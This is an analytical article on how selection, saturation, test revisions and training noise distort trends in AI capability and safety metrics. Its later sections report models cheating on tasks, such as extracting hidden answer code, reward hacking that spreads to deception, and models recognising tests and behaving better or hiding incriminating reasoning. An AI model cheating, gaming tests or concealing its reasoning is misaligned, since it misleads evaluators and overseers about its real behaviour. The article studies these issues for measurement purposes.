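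They also submitted one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher of two ratings, which raises the published rating on average even if the models are identical.

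The main dispute was over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also denied favouring large companies and argued that helping developers find their best model is good. Where variants differ in quality, choosing the best does give users a better model, and the part of the gain due to quality is real.

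Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 real comparisons to estimate the gain due to noise. With a median of 163 comparisons per model, publishing the best of 27 variants raises the score by an expected 45 points. With 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site, the projected gain is 10 points, which raises the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%. Messing's projection agrees well with Arena's estimate, since both imply noise of about 5 points per rating.

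Collecting more comparisons helps less when another AI model does the judging, because the choice of judge and prompt adds errors that extra comparisons do not remove. At the same number of comparisons, Messing projects a gain of 41 points with one judge and one prompt, but only 7 points when averaging over three judges and five prompts.

Private testing continues under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026. Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes played no part in choosing the model, so they dilute the bias, though perhaps slowly. If Arena pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, 60% of the original inflation remains.

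Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested, so they cannot subtract the inflation. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculated how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. In one of their examples, 27 related variants require the same winning margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

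That correlation is hard to estimate even with full data. For one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all questions, but 0.46 when they used the ranking's average score, which weights small and large benchmarks equally. Of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were not significant even without any hidden testing.

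In a time series, a change in the amount of selection matters more than the amount itself. If a developer always published the best of 20 equally good variants, every score would be too high by the same 1.87 standard deviations, and the slope would still be correct. If the developer went from 5 variants to 40, it would add about one standard deviation of false progress. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests the remedy of choosing among candidates on one part of the tasks and reporting the score on the rest. Repeating this over many random splits kept the bias within 0.4 percentage points, even with 50 candidates.

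Developers can also choose which results to present. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview that the team had used different models for different benchmarks when it reported Llama 4's results, according to The Decoder. Suppose a developer tests five equally good variants on ten benchmarks with independent noise. Releasing the variant with the best average raises that average by 1.16/√10 = 0.37 standard deviations of a single score. Reporting the best variant for each benchmark raises it by 1.16 standard deviations, to a level no single model achieved. Publishing only the better five of one model's ten results would raise the average by 0.74.

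Release dates can also distort the slope of a series, because the time between the end of training and release varies. A constant delay would only move the whole series later. Suppose ability grows by 14 points a year and two models finish training a year apart. If the developer releases the first after six months and the second after two months, the releases are only eight months apart, and progress appears to be 14 × 12/8 = 21 points a year.

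## How benchmark saturation and revised tests bend a series

Even with regular releases and complete reporting, scores can rise faster or slower because of the test's scale. Scores on most benchmarks stay near zero at first, climb quickly and then level off near 100%, when the benchmark is saturated. Researchers then revise or replace the test, which can add another bend or a jump to the series.

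### Steady progress on a fixed test

Suppose a score p follows an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, here a logistic curve from 0% to 100%,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × [C − D])),

with ability C, difficulty D and slope a as before. If ability grows by g units a year, the score grows at the rate

dp/dt = a × g × p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so the score rises about five times as fast in the middle as near either end. With a × g = 2 per year, steady progress looks like this:

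| Month | Score | Gain in six months (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | – |
| 6 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 12 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 18 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 24 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 30 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 36 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout, but the half-yearly gain in benchmark score tripled up to month 18 and then fell by two thirds. An analyst would therefore see progress speeding up or slowing down depending on whether the data ended or began at month 18.

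Plotting the logarithm of the score doesn't solve the problem. Near the floor, the score grows almost exponentially, doubling about every four months. Extending that growth from month 0 predicts a score of 95% at month 18, when the true score is 50%. The same applies to any rate that follows such a curve, including a failure rate on a safety test.

### Log-odds and their limits

A better remedy is the logit transform, which converts a score to log-odds:

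logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (C − D).

In the table, the log-odds rise by exactly 1 every six months, from −3 to 3, so the false acceleration and slowdown disappear.

The log-odds transform also stretches the noise near the floor and ceiling. On a test with n independent tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). With 500 tasks, it is 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 5% and 0.45 at 99%. In the example above, 0.45 corresponds to nearly three months of progress. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. A common fix adds half a success and half a failure, but the value for a perfect score then depends only on the number of tasks, and is 5.3 with 100 tasks and 6.9 with 500.

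The curve may also have the wrong limits. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing gives about 25% on a test with four answer options, and that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. Suppose 5% of the tasks have wrong answer keys, so that no model can score above 95%. A rise from 90% to 94% adds 0.55 to the ordinary log-odds, but 1.65 if the analyst uses the true ceiling and calculates ln(p / (0.95 − p)). An analyst who doesn't know about the faulty tasks would see progress slow as scores approach the ceiling. Setting the ceiling too low can make progress appear to accelerate.

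Item response models, which come from educational testing, apply a similar curve to individual tasks and give each task its own difficulty. Tasks of widely varying difficulty extend the useful range of a test. But once an AI model solves nearly all of them, its estimated ability depends on the few hardest tasks.

METR's time horizon works in a similar way, with human working time in place of difficulty. It assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting difficulty vary flexibly with human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes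 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Steady progress would therefore make the horizon grow unusually fast within the flat range. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was inside that range, and later leading models are far above it, so some of the rapid growth in between may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

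### Joining benchmarks into one scale

In an index such as the ECI, the scores of models tested on two benchmarks determine how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and both curves have a slope of 1. The model is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two below the new one's, so the new benchmark is four units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is then four units above the old one's difficulty, even if nobody runs it on the old test.

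The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A unit may still mean something different at the top of the scale than at the bottom, depending on the estimated slopes of the newer benchmarks.

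Those slopes can be hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues had scores for only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the floor, where the curve is flat.

A further objection is that researchers choose benchmarks in response to the models, because they want tests on which the leading models differ. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this could explain why the ECI seems to accelerate in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. These benchmarks favoured the skills that were improving fastest.

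Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Without regularisation, a penalty on extreme estimates, the ratio is about 2. Steeper slopes distort the index only if they are estimated wrongly. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index converts the same rise in scores into 2/1.5 = 1.33 times as much ability. Progress would then appear a third faster after the switch to newer benchmarks, which could explain only part of a doubling in the rate of progress.

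Lewis finds a similar divide among METR's tasks. About a quarter are short, single-step tasks, and most of the others need many steps. If a task requires n steps in a row and a model completes each with probability q, the model completes the task with probability qⁿ. Raising q from 95% to 98% adds 3 percentage points to the success rate on single-step tasks, but raises it from 36% to 67% on 20-step tasks. Models' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, when the models had solved nearly all the short tasks. The 2024 accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon may therefore be a single artefact of both measures coming to depend more on multi-step tasks.

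The main reply is that several metrics built in different ways show the same acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, in time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, though not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark. This agreement rules out some errors that affect only one metric. For example, poor estimates of human working time cannot bend the mathematics index. A faulty link between two public benchmarks cannot bend METR's horizon, because METR tests models on a common set of tasks.

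The three metrics could still agree because of a shared cause. They all depend heavily on multi-step reasoning, and only one benchmark in the mathematics index predates 2024. Lewis estimates that benchmark's slope is 30–40% lower than the others'. WeirdML also has a relatively low slope, so its steady growth fits Lewis's account, but one benchmark is weak evidence for either side.

Ho and colleagues found that their index explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. This doesn't show whether the acceleration is real, because two measures with the same distortion would also move closely together. Lewis calls the case for an artefact far from conclusive. A stronger test would fit the index to one fixed set of benchmarks that both old and new models have taken and no model has saturated. For now, the evidence for an acceleration is stronger for multi-step reasoning than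 for AI ability in general.

### METR's revisions

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used two existing task collections and 66 new short tasks. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the results from the two suites as separate series. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's announcement of the new suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave both models higher values:

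| Model | First suite | New suite, January 2026 | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 320 minutes | 0.14 |

Opus 4.5 came out about three and a half months after GPT-5. Its horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the first suite and 1.5 times as long on the second, which implies doubling times of a little over three months and about six months, respectively. A chart that combined GPT-5's old value with Opus 4.5's new one would show growth by a factor of 2.3, faster than on either suite.

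On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fit. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. The error tended to understate the horizons of weak models, so it made the whole trend too steep.

The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 to 293 minutes, almost exactly its value on the first suite, so comparing only its first-suite and corrected values would miss both revisions.

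Horizon estimates become fragile near the upper limit of a test's task lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but the suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so few tasks determined where the fitted curve crossed 50%. METR found that treating every task under 15 minutes as solved, which can only improve the model's results, lowered the horizon to 9 hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Using only the private tasks gave a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes.

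Errors in the estimated human times also matter, because the longest estimates are more likely to be too high. METR's rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% but hardly changes those of models before Opus 4.5. If that correction is right, some of the recent growth is an artefact. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and most of its alternative estimates stay within the original wide intervals.

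The rule for scoring cheating can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
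|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than 4.5 doublings. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol falls slightly below Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart four months earlier, and progress seems to have stalled. If the cheating attempts are counted as successes, progress seems to have accelerated enormously.

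Each treatment has a weakness. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. METR considers none of the values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Since that judgement relies partly on the trend, it cannot be evidence that the trend continued.

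By then METR had labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the current suite. For its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments.

A further update followed on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful. If tasks that need judgement lower a model's horizon,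 the drop from its earlier value reflects a change of test rather than a slowdown.

### Combining versions of a test

The safest way to continue a series after a revision is to run the old models on the new test, with the same tools and scoring rule. This is not always possible, because developers withdraw old models. If some models have results on both versions, an analyst can estimate an offset from them,

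offset = mean of [log₂(new value) − log₂(old value)],

and add it to the logarithms of the remaining old values. For percentage scores, the difference in log-odds takes the place of the difference in logarithms.

The offset has an error of its own. From GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 alone it would be 0.39 doublings, with a standard error of 0.25. The two models also moved by very different amounts, which suggests that a single constant may not be enough. With more shared models, the analyst can fit a line,

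log₂(new value) = u + v × log₂(old value),

where a value of v other than 1 means that the revision stretches or compresses growth as well as shifting its level.

If no model has taken both versions, a regression can still allow for a jump at the date of the revision. But the estimated jump will include any real advance made at the same time, so showing two separate series is better. An analyst should never join the two sets of values unadjusted. The same applies when scoring rules differ. The 270-hour value for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot go in the same series as the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because it does not follow METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure.

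## Why safety metrics rise and fall between and within training runs

Safety scores can rise and fall even when the test and scoring rule stay the same, because every new model goes through post-training again. They also change between checkpoints of a single training run, so a chart of released models shows only some of the changes.

### Four open model lines over three generations

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five trust benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic statements, and XSTest tests for unnecessary refusals. Fan and colleagues asked each question in three prompt formats and averaged the scores.

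From one generation to the next, scores moved by 8.00 percentage points on average, up or down. Of the 40 steps, 19 (47.5%) went backwards. Rises and falls largely cancelled, so the average net change was a gain of only 2.3 points per step. Qwen's scores moved the most:

| Benchmark | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| BBQ | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
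| ToxiGen | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| XSTest | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |

BBQ scores rose 24.3 points in about four months, from 40.7% for Qwen1.5 to 65.0% for Qwen2, then fell to 43.0% for Qwen2.5. A second gain of the same size would have brought Qwen2.5 to 89.3%.

The reversal doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen2.5 is more biased. This version of BBQ counts correct answers, including on questions where the text gives the answer, so poor reading also lowers the score. Fan and colleagues also cut off every response at 64 tokens (short pieces of text), and one prompt format asked for some reasoning before the answer. A wordier model could lose points by reaching the limit before it answered.

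Across all four lines, 11 of the 20 three-generation series changed direction. A steady trend with little noise would produce almost no reversals. If scores varied independently around a constant level, the middle value would be the highest or lowest two thirds of the time, giving about 13 reversals. A random walk would give about 10. The data fit either of these patterns, though some series improved at both steps, such as Yi's scores on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest.

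To see how much of the movement could be sampling error, Fan and colleagues simulated models that never changed. For each model line, benchmark and prompt format, they pooled the three generations' answers into one success rate and drew new scores from it at random. Over 5,000 simulations, the mean absolute change averaged 2.22 points and exceeded 3.30 points in only one simulation in a thousand.

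This null model treats the three prompt formats as independent, although they contain the same questions. If the formats were perfectly correlated, averaging them would remove no noise, and the null value would be √3 × 2.22 = 3.8 points. That is still less than half of 8.00, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the movement. Fan and colleagues treat the comparison as a measure of effect size, not a formal significance test.

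The average change is also fairly stable. It stays between 6.36 and 9.43 points when any one benchmark or model line is left out, and it is 7.68 points for steps in which the model's size didn't change. But the changes vary widely across model lines and benchmarks. Mistral's scores moved by 3.7 points on average and Qwen's by 11.3, and BBQ alone accounts for over a third of all the movement.

The audit has other limits. All the models have at most 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues ran them in a compressed 4-bit format. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard versions, and two of those use labels produced by a simple rule. The two steps in each series share the middle model, so an error in its score creates a false rise in one step and a false fall in the other. Fan and colleagues kept only totals, so the models cannot be compared question by question, which would be more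 precise. The results may not apply to large commercial models. They also cannot show which change in training moved a score, because data, training methods and sometimes model size changed at once.

### Noise between checkpoints

Tracking a single training run removes many of these differences. But a network's weights change with every batch of training data, so its scores fluctuate. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, had a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The range of 30 independent, normally distributed scores averages about 4.1 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 0.4 points.

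Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of its scores over the last n checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. They trained ten models from different random starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoint scores also varied more across these repeated runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore use neighbouring checkpoints to roughly estimate how much a score would change if the whole run were repeated.

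A bigger test doesn't necessarily reduce this noise. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, has little sampling error but varies a good deal between checkpoints. Averaging several checkpoints helps. The study covers knowledge, mathematics and coding benchmarks, so its figures may not apply to safety metrics.

Scores can also shift systematically near the end of pretraining, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose the best value of w is 0, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is λw²/2, and each update is

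w(next) = w − η × (λw + σε),

where η is the learning rate and σε is random noise from the choice of data, with standard deviation σ. The updates keep knocking w away from its best value. When η is small, the variance of w settles at about ησ²/(2λ), which keeps the average loss about ησ²/4 above its minimum. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes nine tenths of this excess.

Real networks are far more complicated, but the same mechanism can produce a late jump in benchmark scores. Because this jump is a level shift caused by the training schedule, extending a line fitted through it would overstate how fast the model is still learning. Comparing one model's mid-run checkpoint with another's final one would also exaggerate the difference between them.

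### Unwanted behaviour during post-training

Reinforcement learning can move a safety metric much further than checkpoint noise does. If the grader rewards cheating, training makes it more likely. In a simple model, each step multiplies the odds of cheating by a constant factor. If a model cheats on 0.1% of tasks at first and the odds grow 2.72-fold every 100 steps, it cheats on 0.7% of tasks after 200 steps, 13% after 500 and 52% after 700. If the developer then corrects the grader so that cheating loses as much reward as it used to gain, the rate falls as fast as it rose. An analyst who saw only steps 200 to 700 would find a steep upward trend.

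*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two RL runs of OpenAI's o3-mini, one of which had learned to cheat on the automatic checks in programming tasks. A measure of deception about tool use rose over training in the cheating run and fell in the baseline run, so cheating on programming tasks was associated with a change in a different behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut learned on one task can develop into a general strategy of pursuing whatever the grader rewards, which could explain this association.

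Outsiders can follow a behaviour through every stage of training in OLMo 3, a family of open models, because its developer publishes the intermediate checkpoints. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models go through preference training, in which they learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and then RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well an OLMo 3 model distinguished sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones. The score was 0.44 after fine-tuning, 0.39 after preference training, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of RL. The paper describes this as a monotonic improvement despite the dip. The 95% intervals of the first two scores just touch, but a related measure, the overall effect of the methods description, fell from 0.61 to 0.50 with clearly separate intervals, then rose to 0.61 and 0.67. The first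 two stages alone suggest that post-training harms this ability, while the last three suggest steady improvement.

### Models that recognise a test

A falling failure rate is good news only if the model also behaves better outside the test. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. If a model recognises a share r of the test cases, then

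measured failure rate = r × f(recognised) + (1 − r) × f(unrecognised).

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 10% to 50%, the measured failure rate falls from 18.5% to 12.5%, although the model is no safer in ordinary use.

Models' recognition of tests can itself rise and fall during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured it on 444 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each. An AI grader flagged every answer in which the model's written reasoning explicitly considered that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1.2% of written reasoning at the end of pretraining. It rose substantially during fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference training and then rose again during RL. The rise during RL was by a factor of about 1.5 on average across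 five benchmarks, and 2 to 2.5 on one of them, Fortress. The smaller ups and downs during RL happened at roughly the same times across the benchmarks. Independent sampling errors would not line up like this, so the model's general tendency to suspect a test probably changed as well.

The training data explains part of the pattern. On 6,735 safety prompts shared by two of the stages, 21% of the fine-tuning examples contained such remarks, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. The post suggests that recognition dropped because the remarks were less common in the preferred answers than in the fine-tuning examples. A commenter objected that preference training should still have raised the rate, because the remarks were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. The cause of the drop remains unclear because only one checkpoint from that stage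 was published.

The effect on measured safety can be small. The post builds on a study by Goodfire, an AI research company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found recognition in about 3–6% of answers. Refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in those answers than in the others. At the upper end of both ranges, recognition raises the overall refusal rate by 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. With the same 18-point gap, a doubling of recognition from 3% to 6% would raise the rate by about half a point.

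Even that may be too much, because the prompts that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway. Comparing answers to the same Fortress question removes this problem. The OLMo post found that a modest gap in refusals remained and grew during RL, though with high variance. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* edited the reasoning of eight open models, inserting or removing remarks about a test, and found that their answers changed little.

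Safety metrics can also vary with the kind of test a model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 points more often when their reasoning mentioned a test of capabilities than when it mentioned a safety test. An average over both kinds could therefore hide large effects in opposite directions. But mentioning a test may not itself cause the difference. When the researchers restarted Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a mention, the model mentioned the same kind of test again in 66% of cases, which suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had largely determined how the model saw the request.

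*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test, though changing a model's internal features can also disrupt it in other ways.

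How often models say they are being tested may be a poor guide to how often they recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, in all six open models they examined. But how test-like a prompt looked on this internal measure had almost no relation to whether the model's answer mentioned a test, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a model trained to behave differently under test, and found that strengthening an internal signal of recognition made this test behaviour more common without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested.

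These findings complicate the comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so if Astra mentions being tested less often, that could simply mean it leaves more out. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in one test with a built-in temptation, Sol almost always reasoned about how it would be graded. When r is close to 100%, the measured rate is very weak evidence about how a model behaves in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests can establish.

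### Separating the causes of a swing

Even when recognition stays the same, a swing in a safety metric can have at least three causes, each requiring a different comparison: a fix for one behaviour that worsened another, a change in the test or grader, or sampling error.

A fix that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Suppose a model in effect gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for dangerous ones. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 84% of dangerous requests and 16% of harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, these figures rise to 93% and 31%. A chart of dangerous requests alone would show clear progress, even though wrongful refusals have nearly doubled. If users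 complain and the developer restores the old threshold in the next release, both metrics return to their earlier values.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such decisions, separates the threshold from the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 2 before and after the change, so the model has not become any better at recognising danger. An improvement in both rates at once would raise d′. OpenAI reports such an improvement for Astra over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with safer handling of harmful requests and more help with legitimate ones.

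Other system cards show mixed changes. Anthropic reported very low rates of unnecessary refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in some areas, but also some worse responses to users who discussed suicide or self-harm. The two results could reflect a trade-off or have separate causes. Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to Opus 4.5's, but Anthropic found increases in some specific behaviours.

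A developer can isolate the effect of a repair by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the repair and one without, and running the same tests on both. The two o3-mini runs come close to this design. Outsiders can rarely run this comparison, but they can check whether one metric improved as a related one declined.

A change of grader is easier to isolate, because the tester can score the same stored answers twice. Heidari and colleagues' grader rated answers from 0 (no sign of test recognition) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test), with 1 for weak or ambiguous signs and 2 for explicit recognition. They collected 3,000 answers from OLMo 3 models at each stage of training. Two ways of counting the answers of the 32-billion-parameter model give opposite trends:

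| Training stage | Any sign (score 1–3) | Explicit recognition (score 2–3) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.90% | 0.53% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.37% | 0.07% |
| After preference training | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| Final model | 6.10% | 0.13% |

Recognition rises almost sevenfold if any sign of it counts. If only explicit recognition counts, it falls by three quarters, but the numbers are small (from about 16 answers to four). Neither column shows the sharp drop after preference training that the OLMo post reported for a model of the same size. Heidari and colleagues used a different grader and took their prompts from an honesty benchmark, and either could account for the difference.

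Changing graders mid-series is a danger in such work. A reader noticed that an early draft of the OLMo post described three graders for different stages of training. The author replied that the description was out of date and that the published results used one grader throughout.

When a test changes, evaluators again need to run the same model on both versions. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally can't be compared with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore publishes new comparison values for older models. After updating some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it also added Astra's results on the new versions to the card, so readers can see how much the update changed one model's scores.

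Even on the same test, a comparison of two models is biased if testers chose the prompts because the older model failed on them. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the older model's 100 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, also targeted earlier models, and OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower for that reason. A fair estimate of progress needs prompts chosen without regard to either model's results.

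Sampling error is the variation that remains when a tester repeats the test on the same model with new prompts and new answers. Extra answers to the same prompt are less informative than extra prompts. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of answers. Most benchmarks in the OLMo post had 100 prompts and eight answers to each, or 800 answers in all, but the effective sample size was only about 200. This implies a correlation of about 0.43. At a rate of 10%, the standard error is then 2.1 points instead of 1.1.

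Anthropic's tests on impossible coding tasks show why this matters for comparisons between generations. The tasks have no honest solution, so a model can pass the checks only by cheating. The tests report the rate of cheating with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, covers the first two models in the table, and AllThings.How covers the third:

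| Model | Cheating rate, no instruction | Cheating rate, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, the rate dips by 7.5 points and then returns to its starting value. All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per rate. If so, the dip has a standard error of about 11 points and could easily be chance. With the instruction, the rate falls by 25 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, or about 2.7 standard errors, so a real change is more likely there. The two Opus models give the cleanest comparison between generations, because Mythos Preview belongs to a different product tier. Between them, the cheating rate fell by two thirds when the models were told not to cheat and was unchanged otherwise.

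## What smoothing and detrending remove, and what they invent

A close comparison, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, uses only two models. To use a whole series, analysts usually smooth it to reduce noise, or detrend it to study what remains. Every method keeps swings of some lengths and weakens or exaggerates others. Several can also turn noise or drift into what looks like a cycle.

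### Moving averages and year-on-year changes

A moving average replaces each value with the mean of the values around it. Its gain, the factor by which it multiplies a swing's amplitude, depends on the length L of the average and the period P of the swing. For closely spaced readings it is

gain = sin(πL/P) / (πL/P).

A difference subtracts an earlier value from each value. If the gap between them is d, the gain is 2 × |sin(πd/P)|. With L and d both at 12 months, the two methods change a swing as follows:

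| Period of the swing | Left after a 12-month moving average | Left after a year-on-year difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 8 months | 21%, upside down | 200% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |
| 18 months | 41% | 173% |
| 24 months | 64% | 200% |
| 36 months | 83% | 173% |
| 72 months | 95% | 100% |

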